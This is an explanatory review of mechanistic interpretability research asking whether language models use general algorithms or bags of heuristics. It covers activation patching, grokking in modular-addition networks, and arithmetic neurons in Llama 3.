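# General algorithms and bags of heuristics inside language models: the mechanistic evidence

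## What circuits, heuristics and algorithms are in a language model

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text. It should rate "Rome" above the alternatives after "The Colosseum is in", and "42" above the alternatives after "17 + 25 =". Training adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, until such predictions come out right, but nobody writes down the method the network uses to get from the prompt to the answer. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to recover that method from the network. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) compares this work to trying to turn a compiled program back into readable source code. The recovered method might be a general algorithm, one procedure that gives the right answer for a whole class of inputs, including inputs that never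 occurred in training. It might also be a bag of heuristics, many narrow rules that are each right or helpful on a limited set of inputs and whose contributions add up to an answer.

Whether a model relies on many heuristics or a general algorithm affects how its abilities can grow. If skill at a task consists of hundreds of separate rules, training has to produce those rules, and a rule about sums between 40 and 49 does nothing for translation. Ability should then rise gradually, task by task. If many tasks share a procedure, performance on all of them could rise at once when training completes or improves it. This possibility is part of the dispute over whether intelligence has a compact core, a small set of mechanisms that a system could acquire quickly and apply almost anywhere. Neither pattern is guaranteed, since training can produce many small rules at the same time or improve a shared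 procedure slowly.

### From tokens to a prediction

A transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, first cuts the text into tokens. A token is a word, a fragment of a word or a short number. For each token the model looks up a vector, a list of numbers with some hundreds of entries in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones. This vector is the starting value of the residual stream, the running vector at each position in the text. The stream then passes through a stack of layers, and each layer adds to it:

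new stream = old stream + attention output + MLP output

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda et al., 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. A component in layer 20 can use what a component in layer 3 added, because information stays in the stream unless a later component cancels it.

Attention heads move information between positions. At each position, a head computes a weight for that position and every earlier one, then copies in a weighted mixture of their information. Each layer has several heads, which work in parallel and add their outputs to the stream independently. The MLP (multilayer perceptron, or feed-forward) layer works on one position at a time and transforms the information the heads have brought there.

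After the last layer, the model multiplies the stream at the final position by a fixed matrix, the unembedding, to get a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities. Because the stream is a sum, researchers can calculate how much each part's addition raised or lowered the logit of "Rome". They can also apply the unembedding to a vector from the middle of the model to see which tokens score highest. This technique is called the logit lens, and Rai and colleagues warn that it reveals correlations, not causes.

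*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives an invented example of how a head and a neuron can work together to complete "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". At the position of "Peace", the residual stream has no information about "Nobel" until a head in the first layer copies it from the previous position. A neuron in the next layer then fires because both words are present, and raises the logit of "Prize".

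### An MLP layer as a sum of neurons

The neuron in that example is one of thousands in its layer. Leaving out some constants, the output of an MLP layer is a sum with one term for each neuron:

MLP(x) = f(k₁ · x) v₁ + f(k₂ · x) v₂ + … + f(kₙ · x) vₙ

Here x is the residual stream at one position. The vector k₁ holds the input weights of the first neuron, and the product k₁ · x measures how well the stream matches them. The function f turns this product into an activation, which is near zero when there is no match. The neuron then adds its fixed output vector v₁, scaled by the activation. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) puts the usual number of neurons at four times the width of the stream, so a stream of 4,000 numbers would go with about 16,000 neurons per layer.

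*Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020) introduced an interpretation of this formula that many later papers adopted. It treats the input weights as a key that matches some pattern in the text, and the output vector as a value that favors the tokens likely to follow that pattern.

Small contributions of this kind can together single out an answer that no single neuron identifies. Suppose a model is given "17 + 25 =". One neuron fires whenever the sum is between 40 and 49, which takes only a rough estimate of both numbers, and adds 2 to the logits of those ten answers. Another fires when the sum ends in 2 and adds 2 to the logits of 2, 12, 22 and so on. A third fires because 17 is odd and adds 1 to the logit of every odd number, which doesn't help because the answer is even. In total, 42 gets 4 points, 43 gets 3 and 52 gets 2. These numbers are made up, but Nikankin,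 Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, report neurons of roughly this type in Llama 3 and other models.

### How researchers find a circuit

A circuit is the subset of a model's parts and connections that accounts for its behavior on a task. The parts can be components (whole attention heads and MLP layers) or single neurons. Some researchers instead use features, which are directions in the model's activations that represent a recognizable concept, such as "animal".

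The main tool for finding a circuit is activation patching, which replaces a part's activation with the value it takes on another input. Heimersheim and Nanda describe the procedure with two prompts, "The Louvre is in" and "The Colosseum is in". The researcher runs the model on the Louvre prompt and saves its activations, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt while overwriting the output of one part, such as an MLP layer, with that part's saved output. The researcher compares the logits of "Paris" and "Rome", and repeats the patched run for every part of interest. If the "Rome" logit is 4 above the "Paris" logit in the ordinary Colosseum run and 4 below it in the Louvre run, a patch that reduces the difference from 4 to 1 has moved it three eighths of the way to its value in the Louvre run.

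Both prompts are in English and concern the location of a landmark. Parts of the model that handle only these shared features behave the same way in both runs, so patching them changes nothing. The experiment finds the parts that handle the difference between the prompts, and its result holds only for prompts of the kind tested. Replacing the Louvre sentence with an Italian version of the Colosseum sentence would instead locate the parts that track language.

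The direction of the patch also matters. In the Nobel example, with random words as the second prompt, copying the neuron's activation from the "Nobel Peace" run into the random-word run is sufficient to restore "Prize", because that activation already reflects the head's output. Patching the head alone in this direction does nothing, since the word "Peace" is still missing, so a researcher who patches only in this direction would miss the head. Patching from the random-word run into the "Nobel Peace" run shows that both components are necessary, because the model stops predicting "Prize" when either one gets the wrong value.

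The test of necessity misleads when parts are redundant. In some models, backup heads become active when a researcher disables the head that normally does a job. Heimersheim and Nanda cite an estimate that these backups restore about 70 percent of the lost contribution, so the disabled head looks less important than it is. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that changing the metric or the way of corrupting the prompt could also change the interpretation.

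Every patch needs its own run of the model, which becomes expensive with thousands of parts. Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, proposes a shortcut that treats the model as approximately linear around one input:

estimated effect = (new activation − old activation) · gradient

The gradient is the rate at which the output score changes with the activation. Two forward runs and one backward run give the estimate for every part at once. Nanda estimates a speedup of about 30,000 times for all heads at all positions of a 100-token prompt in GPT-2 XL.

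Nanda recommends attribution patching for generating hypotheses that stricter experiments then check, and later evidence supports that caution. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) compared the method's estimates with real patching on a small model and found a weak match (R² = 0.27, where 1 would be perfect). Even so, over three tasks with known circuits, ranking connections by these estimates recovered the circuits better overall than an older automated method based on real patching. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) identified two kinds of failure that make attribution patching overlook important parts. A common refinement, integrated gradients, averages the gradient over several points between the two inputs.

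### Ablation and faithfulness

Ablation removes a part's contribution, either by setting it to zero or by replacing it with its average over many prompts. Zero is an arbitrary value that may never have occurred in training, so accuracy may fall because the value is unusual rather than because the part's contribution is missing. The average is usually less disruptive, but it can also be unusual. Rai and colleagues give the example of activations that lie on a circle, whose average is at the center, where none of the activations lie.

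To test a proposed circuit, researchers ablate everything outside it and measure what remains. Nikankin and colleagues calculate faithfulness as

faithfulness = (C − E) / (M − E)

where C is performance with only the circuit intact, M is the performance of the full model, and E is performance with every part ablated. Suppose the full model scores 1.0, the fully ablated model still scores 0.2, and the circuit alone scores 0.9. Faithfulness is then (0.9 − 0.2) / (1.0 − 0.2) = 0.875. Without the subtraction, an empty circuit would get credit for the 0.2 that remains when nothing works.

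A high faithfulness score is informative only if the circuit is also small, because the whole model scores 1 by definition. The "performance" in the formula need not be accuracy. Nikankin and colleagues, for example, use the logit of the correct answer divided by the highest logit. Scores are also hard to compare across studies. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) examined the ablation procedures in a series of well-known studies and found no two alike. The most important limitation is that faithfulness identifies which components perform the task but not how they perform it.

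### Circuit overlap

Researchers can compare the circuits for two tasks by measuring their overlap, which is the number of components the circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them (the Jaccard index). If one circuit has 20 components, another has 16, and 12 belong to both, the two circuits contain 20 + 16 − 12 = 24 different components, and their overlap is 12/24 = 0.5.

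Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested whether a high overlap between two tasks' circuits shows that the tasks use the same algorithm. They extracted circuits for six tasks, including addition, Boolean logic and science exam questions, in five models with two to four billion weights. Using attribution patching with integrated gradients, they found an average overlap of 0.56 between the component circuits of different tasks. (Two random selections of a tenth of the components would overlap by about 0.05.) Ablating a task's own circuit reduced accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating another task's circuit.

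Circuits made of single neurons, by contrast, had almost no overlap between tasks, except between two sets of questions from the same exam collection. Ablating a task's own neurons reduced performance on that task by 29.4 points more than ablating another task's neurons did. But these circuits varied greatly between examples of the same task. Neurons that recurred in at least half of a task's examples made up only 3.9 percent of a typical example's circuit, compared with 88.6 percent for components.

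The type of component that the circuits share helps explain the contrast. In Llama 3.2 3B, 17 components appeared in all six circuits, and 14 of them were MLP layers. Two tasks can use entirely different neurons in the same MLP layer, so overlap between component circuits is weak evidence of a shared algorithm unless it clearly exceeds the overlap between unrelated tasks. The circuits also depend on the extraction method. When Li and Subramani applied a second method to the same tasks, its circuits overlapped with those of the first by only 0.23.

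### From memorized answers to a general algorithm

A table with a separate entry for every input is at one end of the range. Such a table needs a million entries to add any two numbers from 0 to 999, and it cannot add a pair that is missing from it.

Heuristics are more compact than a lookup table, but they make mistakes. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) defines a heuristic, for comparisons of measurements, as a cue that predicts the model's answer without fully carrying out the correct rule. An example would be "the quantity in the larger unit is larger," which is right for 3 kilometers and 900 meters but wrong for 3 kilometers and 5,000 meters. A weighted sum of several such cues can be right far more often than any one of them. The paper cautions that even when a set of heuristics describes a model's answers well, other mechanisms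 could produce the same answers.

Nikankin and colleagues use the column addition that children learn at school as their example of an algorithm. It works from right to left, adding the two digits in each column and carrying a 1 where necessary. A model can store this procedure without using it, so it might explain column addition perfectly but do its own sums some other way. *SoK* (2023), a survey of memorization in language models, distinguishes an algorithm stored as a description of steps from one that the model executes in its forward pass, the single run through the layers that produces a token.

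The line between these types is relative. *The semantic landscape paradigm for neural networks* (2023) argues that every network with fixed weights runs an algorithm, in the broad sense that its activity is equivalent to executing some algorithm in a formal language. A bag of heuristics is also an algorithm in that sense. The useful question is whether one procedure covers a stated class of inputs, and the answer depends on the class. Column addition, for example, relies on a memorized table of the 100 sums of two single digits. That table is a complete method for adding two single digits. For longer numbers, it is one step in a larger procedure, which is general because it also carries digits and works through the columns in order.

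How attention heads connect also affects what they compute. Elhage and colleagues studied transformers without MLP layers and found that one-layer models amount to tables whose entries make a particular token more likely after a particular pair of earlier tokens. In two-layer models, heads in the second layer can use the output of heads in the first. Together, two such heads can repeat what followed an earlier occurrence of the current token, whichever token that is. Identifying a narrow rule in one neuron or head is therefore not enough to determine what the whole circuit computes.

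### Four tests

The simplest test is whether the mechanism handles inputs that researchers withheld from training. This is easy to check in a small network whose training set they control, but hard in a model trained on much of the internet, because they can rarely prove that a given sum was absent. Success rules out a plain table of answers but not heuristics, since a rule for "sums between 40 and 49" also applies to pairs of numbers that were not in the training data.

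Another test of whether a mechanism is general is whether the model reuses it across tasks. A general mechanism should do the same job wherever that job comes up, whereas a narrow rule should matter only in the cases it covers. Given Li and Subramani's results, the comparison has to include unrelated tasks, and a shared part is stronger evidence when experiments show that it does the same thing in both tasks.

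Ordered steps are more specific evidence of an algorithm. To add 27 and 35, column addition first produces a carry from 7 + 5, then uses it to get 62. If a model works this way, a patch that removes the carry should change the answer to 52. Path patching, which confines a patch to the connection between two parts of the model, can show whether an early part affects the output through a later one. The rules in a bag of heuristics have no such order, so removing one weakens the support for some answers while the others contribute as before.

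Researchers can also test a model on inputs outside the training range, such as numbers longer than any in its training data. Heuristics should fail where no rule applies, while a general procedure should keep working. But failure doesn't prove that the model uses heuristics, because a forward pass has a fixed number of layers. A general procedure that needs one layer per digit will run out of layers on a long enough number, even if every step is correct.

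## Modular addition: a small network that learns an exact method

In modular addition, the count starts again from zero when it reaches a fixed number, called the modulus. On a 12-hour clock, for example, 10 + 3 gives 1. With a modulus of 113, the numbers run from 0 to 112, and 100 + 20 gives 7. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained small transformers on this task and worked out from the weights how the networks solve it. This is still the clearest known case of a network learning a general algorithm.

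Their main network had one layer, with four attention heads and 512 MLP neurons. It received two numbers and an equals sign, and predicted the answer at the equals sign. Each number was a separate token, so nothing in the input indicated that 58 comes after 57. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible sums. The researchers trained the network on 30 percent of them, about 3,830, and tested it on the rest. Training lasted 40,000 epochs, or complete passes over the training sums.

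### Addition as rotation

The network's method places the numbers on a circle. The number a is at the angle wa, where

w = 2πk / P

P is the modulus and k is a whole number called the frequency. With k = 1, the numbers go around the circle in order, like the hours on a clock. With k = 2, each step is twice as long, so counting from 0 to P − 1 goes around the circle twice. Adding two numbers means adding their angles, and a sum that passes P still lands at the right point because a full turn leads back to the same place.

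The embedding, the vector that the network looks up for each token, contains the coordinates of the number's point on the circle, cos(wa) and sin(wa). The attention and MLP layers combine the coordinates of a and b into those of their sum:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

The last step gives every candidate answer c a score:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

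A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 only when the angle is zero or a whole number of turns. Among the candidates, only the correct answer gives such an angle.

Take 3 + 6 with a modulus of 7, where the answer is 2. At k = 1, neighboring numbers are 51.4 degrees apart. The number 3 is at 154.3 degrees, with coordinates (−0.901, 0.434), and 6 is at 308.6 degrees, with coordinates (0.623, −0.782). The identities give

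cos: (−0.901)(0.623) − (0.434)(−0.782) = −0.222

sin: (0.434)(0.623) + (−0.901)(−0.782) = 0.975

These are the coordinates of the point at 102.9 degrees, which is the position of 2. The scores of all seven candidates, at this frequency and at k = 2, are as follows:

| Candidate | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
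| k = 2 | −0.90 | −0.22 | 1.00 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Sum | −1.12 | 0.40 | 2.00 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 |

One frequency is enough to rank 2 first, but 1 and 3 are only 0.38 behind. The second frequency gives high scores to different wrong answers, so adding the two scores increases the lead to 1.60. Using several frequencies matters more with a large modulus. With a modulus of 113 and frequency k = 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998, almost as much as the correct one. At k = 35, the same wrong answer scores −0.990. The main network used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

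The method resembles a bag of heuristics in that the network adds up scores from different frequencies, because no single frequency clearly separates the correct answer from the other candidates. But each frequency applies to every pair of numbers, and all of them follow the same formula. The steps also have a fixed order, because the network must combine the two angles before it can score the candidates.

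### Evidence that the network uses this method

The identities require products such as cos(wa) cos(wb), which adding vectors cannot produce. An attention head can produce them because it multiplies the information it copies by an attention weight that also depends on the input. Nanda and colleagues found that two of the four heads computed approximate products of this kind, each at one frequency, while the other two amplified the embeddings. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a formula with sines and cosines of a single frequency explained more than 85 percent of the variation in activation.

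A good fit could be a coincidence, so the researchers also tested the method by ablation, measuring the effect on the loss (the prediction error that training reduces). Removing any one of the five frequencies from the logits raised the loss significantly. Removing everything except those five lowered it by 70 percent, so the rest of the signal was noise that slightly hurt the predictions. Four more networks, trained from different random starting weights, used the same method with different sets of three or four frequencies.

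### A sudden jump after slow growth

The network did not start with this method. Its accuracy on the training sums quickly reached 100 percent while its accuracy on the test sums stayed low, as one would expect if it had memorized the answers. Test accuracy rose to nearly 100 percent only after about 10,000 epochs. *Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022) first reported this late rise on small, artificially generated datasets and gave it its name.

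Test accuracy rises abruptly, so it can't show whether the network learned the method gradually. Nanda and colleagues used their knowledge of the finished circuit to define two progress measures and tracked them during training. Restricted loss is the error when the logits contain only the key frequencies, so it falls as the circuit improves. Excluded loss is the error on the training sums when the researchers remove only those frequencies. Memorized answers hardly depend on any few frequencies, so a rise in excluded loss means the network has come to rely on the circuit even for sums it had memorized.

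During the first 1,400 epochs, training loss and excluded loss fell together, which indicates that the network was memorizing. Between epochs 1,400 and 9,400, training and test loss stayed flat, but excluded loss rose and restricted loss began to fall because the circuit was growing. Test loss and the sum of the squared weights then both fell sharply between epochs 9,400 and 14,000. The researchers conclude that test loss dropped when training removed the memorized answers, after the general circuit had formed.

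The case shows that a sudden gain in performance can follow thousands of epochs of gradual change inside the network. The two measures don't provide a general way to warn of such gains, because they apply only to this task and Nanda and colleagues could not use them to predict when the jump would come. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, says that researchers have demonstrated progress measures most completely for grokking. It adds that they typically derive such measures from the finished mechanism and then apply them to earlier checkpoints.

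### Why weight decay favors the general circuit

Once every training answer is right, it is not obvious why the network should change at all. The explanation lies in weight decay, a penalty on large weights that the researchers included in training:

total loss = prediction error + (α/2) × (sum of squared weights)

The constant α sets the strength of the penalty. Even when the network answers every training sum correctly, it can reduce its prediction error by raising the logits of the correct answers, which makes its predictions more confident. Larger logits normally require larger weights, which increase the penalty. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) calls a circuit efficient if it produces large logits with small weights. If two circuits in a network both answer the training sums correctly, the network can lower its total loss by strengthening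 the more efficient one and weakening the other.

The amount of training data determines which circuit is more efficient. Memorization has to store each additional sum, so it needs larger weights as the training set grows. The rotation method already gives the right answer for new sums, so its weights don't have to grow. At some critical training set size the two circuits are equally efficient, and above it weight decay favors the general circuit. Grokking also requires the general circuit to develop more slowly than the memorizing one. In a simplified simulation by Varma and colleagues, the delay before generalization disappeared when both circuits developed at the same speed, and generalization never occurred when the general circuit was less efficient.

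The theory also predicted behavior that nobody had reported. If a network that has grokked continues training on a set smaller than the critical size, memorization becomes the more efficient solution again. Varma and colleagues ran this experiment on modular addition with a modulus of 113, and test accuracy fell from 100 percent to nearly zero, which they call ungrokking. The fall came at a sharp threshold in the size of the reduced set, which was the same for every strength of weight decay, as the theory had predicted. They also looked for networks that only partly generalize when trained near the critical size. At least 6 of 200 training runs ended with middling test accuracy, such as 83 percent.

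These confirmed predictions are good evidence that efficiency is part of the explanation, but it can't be the whole explanation, because other researchers have observed grokking without weight decay. Varma and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that training favors efficient circuits even without weight decay, but more weakly. Nanda and colleagues' networks grokked only when trained with weight decay or with dropout, which disables random neurons during training.

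The delay depends on the training setup. Nanda and colleagues found that networks trained on 60 percent or more of the sums generalized immediately, while those trained on 10 or 20 percent had not generalized after 40,000 epochs. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) induced grokking on images, language and molecules, and eliminated it on algorithmic tasks. In *Let Me Grok for You*, Xu, Ni and colleagues (2025) removed the delay on several tasks by copying the embeddings of a smaller, partly trained network into a larger one. Long training does not guarantee generalization. In a single experiment, *Too Big to Think* (2025) trained a network with 10.6 million weights on arithmetic for 1.5 million iterations, and it got none of 40 withheld problems right.

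### The Pizza method

Other networks solve modular addition differently. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) call the rotation method the Clock. They trained one-layer transformers on addition modulo 59 and compared a standard network with one whose attention weights were constant. A head with constant weights can only average the information it copies, so it can't compute the products that the Clock requires. The standard network learned the Clock, and the network with constant attention learned a method the researchers named the Pizza.

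The Pizza also begins by placing the numbers on a circle, but it then takes the midpoint between the two points:

midpoint = cos(w(a − b)/2) × [cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2)]

All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the center of the circle. The network therefore only has to determine which line the midpoint is closest to, and the regions around these lines look like slices of a pizza. For this it needs absolute values instead of products, and MLP neurons can compute those easily. The two methods give candidate c these scores:

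Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The additional factor is a weakness because it shrinks the score when the two numbers are far apart on the circle. On a 12-hour clock, 1 is directly opposite 7, and 2 is directly opposite 8. Both pairs have their midpoint at the center, so the network cannot tell them apart although their sums differ. For 3 + 6 with a modulus of 7, the factor is only 0.22 at k = 1. At k = 2 it is 0.90 because the same two numbers are at different places on that circle, so several circles together can work where one fails. When Zhong and colleagues left the Pizza network with a single circle, its accuracy was 32.8 percent. With three circles, its accuracy was 91.4 percent and the Clock network's was 100 percent.

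Researchers can also use the dependence on a − b to identify the method. After Zhong and colleagues isolated single circles in the Pizza network, the Pizza formula explained about 99 percent of the variation in its logits and the Clock formula about 75 percent. As they varied network width and attention strength, networks switched sharply from one method to the other. Some networks ran several imperfect copies of the Pizza in parallel, and others used methods without circles.

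Correct answers on unseen sums are thus not enough to identify the algorithm, even on a task this simple. Whether the Clock and the Pizza count as different algorithms depends on the level of description. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that both are versions of an approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem. The exact theorem identifies a number by its remainders. For example, if a number below 15 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 and a remainder of 3 when divided by 5, it must be 8. In one Pizza network, the paper found neurons that respond to roughly every fourth number. Groups of neurons with different spacings together identify the answer.

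### Does grokking occur in pretraining?

These networks differ from large language models in ways that limit what we can conclude from them. They had only one task and could devote all their weights to it. They also had no token for any number above 112, so the method is general within a table of 12,769 sums, but nobody could test it on larger numbers. They trained on the same data thousands of times, whereas a language model trains on most of its text about once. Researchers have, however, also found rotation-based addition in the pretrained model GPT-J.

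The delay occurs only when training repeats the same examples. When Nanda and colleagues trained a network on new random five-digit sums at every step, training and test loss fell together and there was no grokking. Grokking returned when they trained on only 700 sums. Even with new sums at every step, the loss fell in sudden drops as the network learned individual digits of the answer, so a skill can appear suddenly without the network first memorizing examples.

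Varma and colleagues note that their explanation of the sharp jump also requires general circuits to be slow to learn but efficient, memorizing circuits to be fast to learn but inefficient, and no circuits to fall in between. They expect language modeling to involve many families of circuits, for spelling, grammar, arithmetic and so on, learned at a wide range of speeds. If so, large models should show many small transitions at different times.

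Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, report such a pattern in OLMoE, a model with 7 billion weights. They took ten checkpoints from its nearly single-pass pretraining and counted a training text as memorized once its loss was low and stayed there. They compared when texts were memorized with scores on mathematics, coding, commonsense and science questions. Performance improved after memorization, with a delay that varied between groups of data. They call this local grokking and write that a jump on most tasks at once "cannot be found in LLM pretraining". OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each input through only some of its MLP blocks. After memorization, different inputs took increasingly similar routes through these blocks, which suggests more shared computation but does not identify an algorithm.

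The evidence for a delay is weaker than the term "grokking" implies. Li and colleagues grouped the test questions by the checkpoint after which the model answered them correctly, and this grouping by itself makes each group's accuracy rise steeply around that point. They also fine-tuned each checkpoint before testing it. In *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (2026), Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues object that the pattern may therefore not come from pretraining alone, and that the study has no validation set to compare with the training data. *Train Smarter, Not Longer* (2026) reports that performance can rise a second time when language models train repeatedly on the same data, but leaves open whether this is grokking.

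Muckatira and colleagues made a closer equivalent of the original comparison. They trained models with 35, 60 and 130 million weights for 2,000 steps and tested whether the models preferred correct sentences, such as one with "this sketch" over one with "this sketches". They separated examples whose key phrase had occurred word for word in the training text from those whose key phrase had not. For five of the six grammatical patterns that met the selection criteria, the 60-million-weight model reached 80 percent accuracy on the phrases that had occurred 100 to 900 steps earlier than on those that had not. Splitting the examples at random did not reproduce this lag.

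As Muckatira and colleagues point out, a model may have encountered a rule in training even if a particular phrase is absent from the training text. Phrases that occur in the text probably also contain more common words, which could make them easier, and random divisions do not rule this out. The lag is also short compared with the thousands of epochs in modular addition. The timing is better evidence on whether there was a broad jump. The overall training loss decreased smoothly, while the grammatical patterns improved at different checkpoints, and the largest changes in attention were in different heads for different patterns.

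## Arithmetic in Llama 3: many narrow rules that add up to an answer

Unlike the networks trained only on modular addition, Llama 3, a family of language models from Meta, picked up arithmetic while learning to predict text of every kind. Nikankin and colleagues studied how it answers short arithmetic prompts and concluded that it relies on many memorized rules, a mechanism they place between a general algorithm and a table of answers. They worked mainly with the 8-billion-weight version, Llama3-8B, and repeated the main experiments on the 70-billion-weight version and two older models, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J.

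Each prompt consists of two numbers from 0 to 300, one of the four basic operations and an equals sign, as in "226 − 68 =". Division drops the remainder, so 45 ÷ 4 gives 11. Llama 3 has a separate token for every number in this range and for every answer the researchers allowed. It therefore reads 226 as one symbol, not as three digits, and has to produce 158 in a single forward pass.

Llama3-8B correctly answers 97 percent of the additions, 96 percent of the subtractions, 84 percent of the multiplications and 92 percent of the divisions. Pythia scores 30, 4, 27 and 75 percent, in the same order, but its division score overstates its ability because half of the division prompts have the answer 0.

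### From the prompt to the neurons

Nikankin and colleagues found the circuit by activation patching. They paired each prompt with a random one that has a different answer, such as "21 + 17 =", patched one attention head or MLP layer at a time, and measured how far the probabilities moved from 158 toward 38:

effect = ½ × [(P\*(38) − P(38)) / P(38) + (P(158) − P\*(158)) / P\*(158)]

P is a probability before the patch, and P\* is the same probability after it. If a patch raises the probability of 38 from 0.01 to 0.02 and lowers that of 158 from 0.9 to 0.6, the two terms are 1 and 0.5, and the effect is 0.75.

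The results suggest the following sequence for "226 − 68 =". The first MLP layer adds information about each number at that number's position. One neuron there fires for numbers near 17 or 170, another for numbers above 100, and another for numbers that end in 8. Attention heads then copy this information to the equals sign. Three heads do this for all four arithmetic operations, with one copying from the first number, one from the operator and one from the second number. From layer 16 on, the MLP layers at the equals sign turn the copied information into an answer. A simple classifier trained on the model's activations could predict the correct answer with high accuracy only at the equals sign, and only from about layer 16.

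The circuit consists of all the MLP layers and a few attention heads, six for most operations and 20 for multiplication. Its average faithfulness is 0.96, but because it keeps every MLP layer, this score mainly shows that the model needs very few of its heads. Patching single neurons in the 16 later MLP layers was more informative. Nikankin and colleagues kept only the 200 most important neurons in each of these layers, about 1.5 percent, for a total of 3,200 per operation. Faithfulness remained high when they replaced the rest with their averages.

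The researchers report that roughly 45 percent of an operation's important neurons are unique to it, so they analyze four separate circuits. That figure is hard to reconcile with the average overlap of 54 percent they report between the neurons of two operations. If two sets of 3,200 neurons share 54 percent of the distinct neurons in them, they have about 2,240 in common, and only 30 percent of each set is missing from the other. The 45 percent may be the fraction of distinct neurons across both sets that is not shared. Under either interpretation, the operations have many more neurons in common than the unrelated tasks that Li and Subramani compared.

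### Five types of rule

To see what a neuron responds to, Nikankin and colleagues plotted its activation for every pair of numbers. Many of the plots showed stripes, blocks or grids that a person can describe in a few words. From these they defined five types of heuristic:

| Type | The neuron fires when | Example from Llama3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Range | a number or the result lies in an interval | result from 150 to 180 (subtraction) |
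| Remainder | a number or the result leaves a certain remainder | result divisible by 8 (subtraction) |
| Digit pattern | a number or the result has certain digits | result with 6 as its tens digit (addition) |
| Identical operands | both numbers are the same | raises the logit of 0 (subtraction) |
| Multi-result | the result is one of two to four unrelated values | 1, 2, 7 or 8 (division) |

A neuron can belong to several types. One neuron in the last layer raises the logits of the numbers from 250 to 259 more than those of any other number. It counts as two range heuristics, one for results from 240 to 270 and one for results from 250 to 300, and as a digit-pattern heuristic for results with 5 in the tens place.

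The researchers call a heuristic direct if the neuron responds to both numbers and its output vector raises the logits of matching answers. The neuron for results from 150 to 180 is direct and contributes to 158 in the running example. In an indirect heuristic, the neuron responds to only one of the numbers, and its output vector often has no visible relation to the answer. For example, a neuron in layer 16 fires when the first number is below 100, but the tokens whose logits it raises most include 922, 169 and 322. Later layers probably use its output.

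An automated procedure then compared each neuron with each possible rule. If a rule covers k prompts, the procedure lists the k prompts for which the neuron is most active and calculates

score = (prompts on the neuron's list that the rule covers) / k

For a direct heuristic, the paper multiplies the neuron's activation by the logit that the neuron's output vector gives to the correct answer before scoring the match. A neuron matches a heuristic if the score is at least 0.6. By this standard, 91 percent of the 3,200 neurons for each operation implement at least one heuristic.

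### How a few rules single out one number

In this invented example, three neurons together single out 158. One adds a point to every answer from 150 to 180, another to every answer that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 5, and the third to every answer that leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 7.

| Candidate | 123 | 151 | 153 | 158 | 165 | 168 | 193 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From 150 to 180 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
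| Remainder 3 (÷ 5) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Remainder 4 (÷ 7) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Numbers that satisfy both remainder rules are 35 apart, and the range contains 31 numbers, so only 158 can get three points. The model doesn't need a neuron specifically for 158. The same three neurons can contribute to many other answers, so a limited number of rules can cover tens of thousands of prompts. In the real model, the rules differ in strength and many overlap.

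### What happens without the rules

If the labels are right, removing a heuristic should mainly affect the prompts it covers. Nikankin and colleagues tested this by setting all neurons of one heuristic to zero and measuring accuracy on 100 prompts that the heuristic covers and 100 that it doesn't. For most heuristics, accuracy fell more on the covered prompts, where it dropped by an average of 29 percentage points from 95 percent.

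With the neurons removed, the model still answered about two thirds of the covered prompts correctly. The researchers give two reasons. Some neurons fire for only part of the prompts that their rule covers, so removing them doesn't affect the rest of those prompts. Each prompt also activates rules of several types, so the remaining rules can often still raise the right answer above its competitors.

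They therefore also removed the neurons for several heuristics at once. For each prompt, they used the two numbers and the correct answer to work out which heuristics should apply, then removed the neurons that best matched them. Accuracy fell much further than when they removed the same number of neurons for heuristics that didn't apply. The result held for both sizes of Llama 3 and, to a lesser degree, for Pythia and GPT-J. This is the strongest evidence in the study because the labels predicted which neurons mattered for a particular prompt.

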